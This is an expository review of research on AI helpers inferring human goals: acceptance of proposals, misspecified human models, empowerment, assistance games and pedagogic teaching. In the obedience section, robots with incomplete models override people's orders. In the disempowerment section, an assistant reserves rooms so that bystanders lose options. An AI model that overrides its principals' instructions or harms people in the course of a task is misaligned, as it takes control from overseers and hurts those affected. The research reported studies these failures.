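Rejecting bad advice is only free if it takes no effort to see that it is bad. A programmer may turn down a large rewrite that would improve their code because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this effort in the probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d)))).

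Here ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for the person, and d is how far it is from what they have now. The function g converts this distance into how hard the proposal is to check, ρ sets how much that difficulty matters to this person, and κ sets how decisively they respond. In the experiments g(d) is d², so doubling the size of a change makes it four times as hard to check.

Suppose ρ is 0.3, κ is 1 and each step of a four-step change is worth 1. The whole change is worth 4 but has a burden of 4.8, so the person accepts it 31% of the time. If the helper splits the change in half, each half is worth 2 and has a burden of 1.2, so the person accepts each half 69% of the time and accepts both on the first offer 48% of the time. Even a helper that knows exactly what the person wants should therefore propose half of it first.

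The helper may not know how much the burden matters to a particular person, but it can learn this from their answers to its proposals. Nearly everyone accepts a tiny change and rejects an enormous one, so neither answer reveals much. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one the person will probably reject. In their example, that proposal is about three steps away, and the person accepts it less than one time in five. A helper that only tries to get its next proposal accepted will miss this information.

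Their planner considers how each possible answer would change the helper's beliefs and what the helper would propose next. They tested it on simulated people who wanted to reach the end of one of four branches. The helper had five proposals to get them there. When checking took a lot of effort, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. A helper with the same model of the person that looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%. One that always proposed whatever looked most valuable never succeeded, while one that proposed at random succeeded in 9.5%. When checking took less effort, the planner had no advantage and sometimes did slightly worse.

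A second test allowed only two proposals, and the best approach was to use the first to find out what the person wanted. The planner did this every time and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. A version that also looked two proposals ahead, but didn't account for how the first answer would change its beliefs, reached it in 55.5%. The values to the person were much closer, at 4.73 and 4.54, because the other goal was nearly as good. As in De Peuter and Kaski's tests, the simulated people behaved exactly as the model assumed, though the helper had to learn some of the model's settings.

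### When the helper can skip the prediction

A helper that knows the goal doesn't need to predict the person if it can finish the task alone and the person stays out of its way. In the inventory test, the helper that knew the owner's true reward scored 187.6 without a model of the owner's habits, because the owner no longer made decisions. But a robot that can cook soup by itself still has to predict where people will walk if it shares a narrow kitchen with them.

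Skipping the prediction is also safe if the person can ignore bad help without being worse off, as in the original door game. But the helper may then help less than it could. In that game, opening doors at random would have saved players only about half as much as predicting what they would do did.

A person who ignores bad help still has to recognise that it is bad, which takes effort, and still faces the consequences of any earlier help they accepted. The programmer has to spend time on the rewrite before rejecting it. The driver can ignore the instruction to take the second turning, but by then they have already left their usual route.

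The navigation program could safely suggest the shortcut to a driver who either follows all its instructions or ignores them all. Such a driver arrives in 20 minutes if they follow the instructions and in the usual 30 if they ignore them, so the program doesn't need to predict which they will do.

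## What if the model of the person is wrong, and can a helper do without one?

Suppose a player in the door game can go east to some gold or west, away from it, and they go east. The obvious explanation is that they want gold and know how to get it. But they might want to avoid gold and have a tendency to pick whatever action is worst for them. The near-rational rule cannot separate these explanations. If going east is worth 1 to the player, going west is worth −1 and K is 1, the rule predicts that they go east with probability

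e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88.

For the player who wants to avoid gold, both values change sign. If K also changes sign, so that worse actions become more likely, the prediction is still 0.88. A helper can't tell the two players apart however long it watches them, but opening the east door helps one and harms the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's reward. A person's *planner* is the rule that turns their reward into behaviour, including all their biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. More data can't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy. An observer who assumes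 nothing about the planner can't rule out rewards under which its own actions are at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The player who wants to avoid gold and plans badly takes only a couple of extra minus signs to describe. Some empty explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. A realistic account has to be much longer, because it must specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what this person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

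Inferring goals therefore requires assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. People make these assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. For example, the helper in the door game assumed that players wanted the objects they picked up, which was safe because the researchers had assigned the goals.

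One sensible assumption rules out the possibility that a player fetches gold out of hatred for it. It is harder to choose between ordinary explanations, such as whether the baker who runs out of croissants dislikes leftovers or misjudges demand. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah describes an attempt to learn people's biases and rewards together. He and his colleagues trained a neural network to find a planner and a reward that, combined, would reproduce the behaviour of simulated people. Without further assumptions, the network could reproduce the behaviour, but pursuing the rewards it inferred earned about zero true reward on average. One remedy was to start from a planner that makes perfect decisions and let training adjust it. Another was to supply the true rewards for some of the tasks, so that the network could learn the biases there and apply them to the rest.

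### Unlimited data and no list of mistakes

Christiano calls one version of the problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle. It assumes unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants, and Christiano thinks this is still wide open.

A more accurate model of a person isn't necessarily a better guide to their goals. On its own, even a perfectly accurate model only lets a machine copy the person. To do better than the person, the machine has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard, and an accurate model doesn't identify those parts. The model of the person's errors, he writes, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepts that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another,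 but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

Some kinds of help avoid this problem. A helper that opens doors along a player's northern detour doesn't need to know whether the detour is a mistake or a preference, because the player saves the same effort either way. The helper does need to know when deciding whether to suggest the shorter route.

### What a wrong model infers

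A helper's estimates can be wrong just because it hasn't seen enough of the person. They can also be wrong because its model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the person. In that case, more data may make the helper more confident without making it more accurate.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a perfectly rational person would either start on the first day or never do it. Alice waits until the last day. After she has relaxed for six days, a program that models her as rational apart from random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the program attributes the whole sequence to random slips, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost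 to its starting value. A second program, which allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

A helper can also be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, the helper may conclude that they wanted a walk. If it is wrong about what a person can do, it may infer that they dislike an option they never had. It can also mistake a demonstration meant to teach it for ordinary behaviour.

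Checking the model's predictions may not reveal the error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal, but slightly wrong about how the person pursues it, could easily do worse, and a designer who chose the more accurate model would then choose the one with the wrong goal.

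### When small errors stay small

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a discouraging answer for the worst case and a more hopeful one for ordinary cases. The paper studies programs that choose the reward under which the recorded actions are most likely, and measures the model's error as its KL divergence from the person's real policy.

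In the worst case, the model can be arbitrarily close to the real policy, in every state and for every possible reward, and still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. The proof applies to continuous actions, such as steering. Suppose a recording shows a driver turning the wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees. The real driver could be especially likely to choose that exact angle under a quite different reward, but otherwise behave just as the model predicts. The two policies would be almost identical, because they would differ only over a very narrow range of angles. But the program infers the reward only from the recorded actions, and the model would give the wrong probability for every one of them.

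Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to have biases that fall on precisely the recorded actions. They show that the error is limited if the policies satisfy a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Write θ for the numbers that describe the true reward, θ̃ for the program's estimate and D for the average divergence between person and model in the states the person visits. Then

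expected value of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where c is larger when the probability of an action falls off more sharply as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. Halving the error in the model halves the limit. Roughly, the condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. It seems natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

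Hong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who underestimated how often they would be knocked off course, or who cared too much about immediate rewards. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned this behaviour and treated the clone as the real person. As they moved the program's model from near-perfect play towards the clone, the program's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, though the program only had to infer a single number, the position of the pad.

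Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between rewards, because two rewards can be numerically close but rank every plan in opposite order, such as rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for going east. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance based on how rewards rank policies, and prove that the near-rational model then does not guarantee that a small error in the observed policy leads to a small error in the reward.

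When someone's choices are nearly even, an error of one percentage point in estimating their habits can reverse the helper's conclusion about what they prefer. Using the near-rational model, the helper would infer a slight preference for the east if the person went east 50.5% of the time, but for the west if they went east 49.5% of the time. The helper also can't assume that the person hardly cares, because someone with a strong preference who acts very erratically would produce the same percentages.

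Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the *discount rate* γ, which is how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and add

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. For someone with discount rate γ, the amount gained on entering each state cancels with the amount lost on leaving it, so their behaviour doesn't change. A program that assumes γ is 0.99 therefore can't tell whether the addition is part of the reward. If the person's real rate is 0.98, the amounts no longer cancel, and 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at every step. The numbers can be as large as you like. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the leftover is 10 each time the person enters it, ten times the value of a piece of gold worth 1. The two rewards can then rank plans quite differently, however close the assumed rate is to the real one. The same problem arises if the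 program is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

Under the near-rational model, however, getting the person's noise level wrong doesn't change the inferred ranking, as Skalse and Abate had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A wrong K only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward.

These theorems concern what a program can guarantee when the reward could be almost anything, and they don't contradict the Lunar Lander results. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems. For example, a helper that considers only wood, food and gold as possible goals rules out rewards that assign an arbitrary number to each state. But the restriction only works if the person's real goal is one of the goals the helper considers.

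### Obeying the person or inferring what they want

One precaution against a wrong model is to have the machine obey the person's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when this is better than inferring what the person wants. In each round of its model, a person orders a robot to take an action, but the robot can take a different one. They share a reward, a weighted sum of the features of each action, but only the person knows the weights.

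If the robot's model is correct, inference never does worse on average than obedience. It does better when the person sometimes gives bad orders, because the robot can work out the weights from many orders and then disobey the bad ones. The more erratic the person is, the more the robot can gain this way, although it takes longer to learn from them.

The advantage can disappear if the robot doesn't account for something the person cares about. Suppose a robot that books hotels considers only price. It finds rooms for 50, 100 and 150, and the person orders the middle one because it is quiet. No weight on price makes the middle room the best, because someone who likes low prices would do better with the cheapest room and someone who likes high prices would do better with the most expensive. The robot can't explain the order, so it overrides it and books one of the other two rooms.

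In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features at first obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over simply following orders. A designer who isn't sure whether people care about noise should therefore include it as a feature.

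Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect when it may be missing a feature. They used a robot that estimates the weights by *maximum likelihood*, choosing those that make the orders most probable. Given only one order, this robot obeys if any weights would make the ordered action the best choice. The robot can therefore start by obeying ten orders and check, for each one, whether the weights it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If they often wouldn't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this rule improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

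A kitchen helper could use a similar check. If none of its eight recipes makes the cook's actions likely, it should stop fetching ingredients. The check can't detect every error, though. For eight days, a model of someone who doesn't care about her paper fits the procrastinating Alice very well.

### Helping without a goal

Another way to avoid inferring the wrong goal is not to infer one. A helper can try to increase what the person is able to do, whatever they want to do with it. The usual measure is *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a state s as

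E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S′ is the state they end up in, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. I is the *mutual information* between A and S′, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions, including ways they never would.

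If actions have predictable results, the second term is zero and empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone shut in a room has an empowerment of 0 bits. If a helper opens one door and the person can go through it or stay, there are two possible results, or 1 bit. With three doors to three different rooms, there are four results, or 2 bits. A second door into the same room adds nothing, and neither does a door too small to get through.

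Increasing a person's empowerment has several advantages over inferring their goal. The helper needs no list of possible goals, so the real one can't be missing from it. The helper also doesn't have to decide which of the person's habits are mistakes. The approach also leaves the person in charge. Du and colleagues give the example of someone whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, but a robot that increases their empowerment moves the objects so they can walk.

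Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. Over 100 trials, the success rates and the average number of steps in successful trials were:

| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
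| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Infers the goal with every space as a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1 steps) | 100% (1.91 steps) |

Goal inference was the best method when the list of goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise it sometimes failed completely, because the helper moved a block onto the person's goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, so it never moved the block away. A helper that increases empowerment would have moved it to free the person. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods. That seems sensible, since the empowerment helper never failed but took nearly twice as many steps in the centre as goal inference with the short, correct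 list.

Empowerment measures what people could do and ignores what they are likely to want, a weakness that shows in the folder predictor but not in the grid. If the helper looks ten clicks ahead, for example, the person can probably reach all 226 folders whatever it suggests, so every suggestion gives the same empowerment. If it looks only one click ahead, it should open the folder with the most subfolders to maximize empowerment, even if nobody has used them for years. The folder predictor saved clicks by predicting which folder the person was likely to want.

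### Counting what people actually do

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) changes the measure to take account of the person's behaviour. Instead of considering every way the person could act, it uses the policy they really follow. The result is *effective empowerment*,

average of Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, s⁺ is a state some way into the future, and γ gives later steps less weight. A neural network learns to estimate the mutual information from records of play, which makes the method practical in larger environments. It did better than earlier empowerment methods in harder versions of the grid with blocks, and it also worked in Overcooked.

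The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower limit on the square of the person's reward, averaged over all the goals they might have. The theorem assumes that these goals are spread evenly over the possible states, that the person can eventually reach any state, and that the person is near-rational. The near-rational model is therefore still used, but only in the proof. The result supports empowerment as a policy for helping strangers about whom the helper knows nothing. It gives much less support for using empowerment to help one person who wants gold today.

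Increasing one person's influence can also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team unable to arrange their own work. This can happen without the assistant intending it, because its objective doesn't include the other people's flexibility.

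Yang and colleagues trained a helper to increase a user's effective empowerment in grids that also contained a bystander and movable boxes. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference helper, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained helper left the bystander with less empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids. These percentages don't measure how much empowerment the bystander lost, and the simulated bystanders couldn't adapt to the helper's actions.

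The rate varied widely with the helper's objective, even in the same grids, and a more capable helper didn't always do more harm. Designers could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the user's. Goal inference doesn't avoid the problem either, because an assistant that correctly worked out which meetings the manager wanted would reserve the same rooms.

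### How much of the policy model is left

A helper can calculate effective empowerment without knowing anyone's goals, but it needs statistics about what people do. Effective empowerment is zero whenever the person's next action is certain. If someone always goes east from a particular room, the helper learns nothing from seeing them do so, no matter how many doors are open. A helper designed to increase effective empowerment should therefore get the person through such moments quickly, to the next point where their action is uncertain.

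In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant on this principle. It suggests code for the programmer to accept or reject. Such assistants often start well but write too much, so the programmer accepts a large block and then has to repair the part based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

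The assistant is trained on programs that people had already written. At a random point in a program, another language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest stretch of the real text whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three have a combined probability of 0.81, but the fourth lowers it to 0.24. The assistant therefore learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

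In a study with 18 participants, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. In tests with a language model playing the programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary supervised learning.

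This assistant never infers what the programmer is trying to build, but it depends on a policy model throughout. The language model that scores the continuations predicts what a programmer would write next, and the assistant learns to copy what programmers wrote. Unlike plain imitation, it uses the uncertainty in the language model's predictions to decide when to stop. But those predictions are about programmers in general, so if one programmer has an unusual way of doing a routine job, the assistant could write the usual version with complete confidence.

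A helper can also learn by trial and error instead of using an explicit model of the person. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 shared-control method by Reddy and colleagues that needs no list of goals or description of how the machine moves. The controller receives the current state and the person's command, and learns from rewards which actions tend to work. To keep the person in charge, it changes their command only when it estimates that the command's value is below the best action's by more than a set margin. For example, if the best action has a value of 10 and the person's has a value of 8, the controller keeps the command when the margin is 3 but changes it when the margin is 1.

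This controller can learn something about how people's commands depend on their goals without being programmed with a model of the person. For example, it may learn that people who push the joystick left usually need to land on the left. Du and colleagues say that it has to infer the goal implicitly, and that this is very hard to learn. It also needs a reward during training that depends on whether each landing succeeded.

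Du and colleagues added empowerment to this method and tested it with real players in Lunar Lander. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in a continuous game, so they simulated random sequences of actions and used the spread of the final positions instead. The helper learned to keep the spacecraft stable, and players landed successfully more often. It did not outperform a helper that knew where the player was trying to land.

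The original form of empowerment relies least on a policy model, because it depends on everything a person could do rather than what they usually do. But the helper must still know which actions the person can take. In the grid, Du and colleagues' helper assumed that the person could move into any free space next to them. A helper that made the same assumption in a real building might clear the way to a staircase for someone in a wheelchair.

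## What changes when the person knows they are being helped?

Nearly all the helpers described so far assume that the person acts without considering what the helper will learn. That assumption is reasonable for someone saving a file, but less so for someone who knows a robot is watching and will do the job tomorrow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A person who wants the robot to learn might explain each step, show it where the spare coffee is, and demonstrate what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. A helper that expects efficient behaviour could misinterpret these teaching actions.

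### A game with one secret

To give the person a reason to teach, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the problem into a game for two players. They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later papers usually call it an *assistance game*. It has states, an action set for each player, and probabilities for what happens after each pair of actions, as in the hidden-goal decision process. The reward is

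R(s, a, a′; θ),

where a is the person's action, a′ is the helper's, and θ stands for what the person wants. Both players receive this same reward, but only the person knows θ. Both know how likely each θ was at the start, and each sees everything the other does.

The hidden-goal model fixes the person's policy in advance. A solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, so the person teaches only if a better-informed helper will gain enough reward to make up for what is lost by teaching.

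Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the helper needs only the current state and its belief about θ to choose an action, not the full history. We can see why by imagining a coach who sees everything the two players do but doesn't know θ. Before each move, the coach gives the helper an action and gives the person a rule to apply to their own θ, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, bread if you want a sandwich".

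The coach is a single planner facing a partially observable decision process, in which a belief state always adequately summarizes the past. The helper has seen what the coach has seen, so it holds the same belief. This works because θ is the only thing the person knows that the helper does not. If both players kept receiving private information, each would have to track what the other might have seen, and the problem would be far harder.

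The theorem describes the best the person and helper could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Real people and helpers have no one to coordinate them in advance, so they have to arrive at compatible policies some other way.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show when teaching pays. A person wants office supplies, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on paperclips. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth

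θp + (1 − θ)q.

The person goes first and makes two items, which can be two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The helper then works alone and can make 90 of either kind or 50 of each. At the start, it considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. The helper sees two staples, so θ could be anywhere from 0 to 1/3, with an average of 1/6. By a second theorem, the helper can plan as though θ were 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15. If the helper copied the person and made two staples, they would be worth 1.67.

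Those thresholds only illustrate the helper's reasoning. Someone who wanted to maximize the value of their own two items would make two staples if θ was below 1/2 and two paperclips if it was above. They would have no reason to make one of each unless θ was exactly 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration by expert*. A helper that expects this behavior will respond to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each.

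Now suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more:

| | Person makes two staples | Person makes one of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the person's items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Value of the helper's items | 45.90 | 50.00 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the helper's. In general, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. The same calculation for two paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.55, so the person should make one of each whenever θ lies between these values.

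The helper's best responses stay the same once it knows the person is doing this, so the two policies are an *equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing alone. The expert's policy is not part of an equilibrium, because the person has a reason to abandon it even when the helper expects it.

Teaching helps only slightly in this game. It makes a difference for only about 11% of possible preferences, and averaged over all preferences, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem shows that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but it doesn't show that the loss is large.

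### Performances and lessons

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer difference in simulations of a robot on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. The person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random place and acted alone. In an expert demonstration, the person steered straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was but little else. In an instructive demonstration, the person also took the robot to the second-best area.

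To find an instructive path τ, the simulated person maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path includes, so the first term is the reward the path earns. φ_θ is the average amount of each feature that a robot would predict for someone with reward θ. The second term penalises paths that differ from this average and so would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the weight of the penalty.

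The test compared both kinds of demonstration on each of 500 random reward settings, with either three or ten features. The robot's regret, the reward it lost by not having the true reward function, was significantly lower after instructive demonstrations, even though it used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't account for teaching. It learned best when it modeled the person as somewhat noisy. If the robot assumes the person is perfect, many different rewards predict the same path, so the person can't show which one is right.

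Performing a task efficiently is therefore different from teaching it well, and people seem to know this. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Some colours were safe and others lost them points. Half the people were only earning points for themselves, while the other half knew that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid. Those teaching visited more kinds of safe tile and often went back and forth over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others.

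A standard inverse reinforcement learning program inferred the true reward better from the lessons than from the ordinary performances. But extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty in this task, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. People might teach less when each detour is penalized.

### A helper that expects a lesson

A helper can learn more from a person's actions if it knows the person is trying to teach it. Borrowing terms from the study of how people communicate, researchers call a person *pedagogic* if they choose actions partly to inform the helper, and a helper *pragmatic* if it interprets those actions with that in mind. For example, if someone asks for an even number and you want them to understand the idea, 202 is a better answer than 2.

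*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives an example in which the person teaches by doing nothing. A person and a robot are making either a sandwich or a soup. The sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and the soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Each of them can prepare one unit per turn. The robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. A person who ignored the robot's uncertainty about the recipe might prepare bread, which both recipes also need. In the best solution, the person prepares tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes.

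In games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the best pair of policies always produced the right meal. When the simulated person acted as though alone and the robot used inverse reinforcement learning, the pair failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues could solve these games because they removed most of the coach's work. With five actions and eight possible meals, the coach has 5⁸ = 390,625 rules to choose from. But the person knows θ, so the program can calculate what the person would do for each plan the robot might follow and ignore every other rule. For a game with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The method also allows for a person who makes mistakes, provided it is known how much more likely the person is to choose better actions.

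*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) modelled such a person with the near-rational rule. In its kitchen task with four recipes, a fairly reliable simulated person and a pragmatic robot made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the person was very erratic, the figures were 29% and 24%, because the robot can't learn much from actions that are mostly noise.

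These people were all simulated, and they taught exactly as the robot expected. Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with real people, which they call very preliminary. It gave some encouraging signs that people teach a robot they are working with.

### Teaching that nobody programmed

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two neural networks together on a grid of objects, without calculating a solution or programming either network to teach. Both networks gained a point for each target object and lost a point for each wrong one, but only the first network, which stood in for the person, was given the kind of object that counted as the target. The networks could communicate only by moving around.

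When the first network lost 0.4 points for each step, it made a few informative moves and left most of the collecting to the helper. The pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for a network trained to play alone. When each network could see only the squares next to it, the helper followed its partner until it saw a revealing move. In another version, the helper already knew the target half the time, so its partner didn't reveal it unprompted. Instead, the networks developed a form of question and answer. A helper that didn't know the target would move into its partner's view, and the partner would step towards the object only if it was worth collecting.

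Ten people then replaced the first network. They scored 4.2 with the helper and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement, but pairs of trained networks scored 4.6. People with the helper fell short of the networks only because of the 12% of games in which the helper collected the wrong kind of fruit throughout. The helper had learned to interpret one partner's movements, and some people moved differently.

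### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse, expecting a lesson from someone who isn't giving one or failing to notice one. They call a person *literal* if they simply pursue their goal, and a helper literal if it assumes that people do. For any game in which both players share the reward, they prove that the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

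1. a pedagogic person with a pragmatic helper
2. a pedagogic person with a literal helper
3. a literal person with a literal helper
4. a literal person with a pragmatic helper

The proof has three steps. A pragmatic helper is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal helper does. The pedagogic person chose their behaviour to suit a literal helper, so a literal helper does at least as well with them as with a literal person. A literal helper is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic helper does. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one is therefore safer than the reverse mistake.

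Suppose a robot is trying to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with a probability of 1/2 that this is forbidden. It sees someone keep to the pavement. If the grass were allowed, a literal person would keep to the pavement half the time, so a literal robot raises the probability that it is forbidden to 2/3. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was, so a pragmatic robot concludes that it is certainly forbidden. If the person was in fact just taking one of two equally good routes, the pragmatic robot is overconfident, because the probability should be only 2/3.

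Milli and Dragan tested this on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As predicted, the pragmatic helper did badly with people who weren't teaching. It also did slightly worse than the literal helper with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is surprising, because the pragmatic helper used a leading model of human teaching, with settings chosen to match people's demonstrations.

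One reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic helper's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal helper's. Real people must therefore have differed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the pragmatic helper a model that predicted these people better didn't improve its accuracy. As in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the boring task, a model can predict behaviour better but be no better, or even worse, at inferring the goal.

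### One round of reasoning

In a July 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the block game described earlier to defend pragmatic helpers. The person in the game wants either both new blocks at the side or an L. A literal robot that initially gives the side shape a 25% probability builds the L whatever the person does.

The remedy is to work out how a person would act if they knew the robot was literal. Suppose each correctly placed block earns a point, each misplaced one loses a point, and the robot chooses by the near-rational rule with K set to 1. If the person starts at the side, the robot assigns the L a probability of 60% and completes it 60% of the time. If the person starts on top, the robot assigns the L a probability of 100% and completes it 88% of the time. Someone who wants the L should therefore start on top, so starting at the side clearly signals the other shape. A pragmatic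 robot that uses this reasoning builds the right shape every time, whatever probabilities it started with.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if every goal has an action that signals it and no other goal, and if signalling does not leave the players worse off. The players then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

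The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, who acts on any advantage, however small. If K is 10, the literal robot completes the L about 98% of the time after a block at the side and almost always after one on top. A real person might not notice a difference of two percentage points. The study didn't test the method on people.

The same game shows what is at stake in assuming a teacher. If one person in four wants the side shape, the pairs build the right shape this often:

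| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 62.5% |
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |

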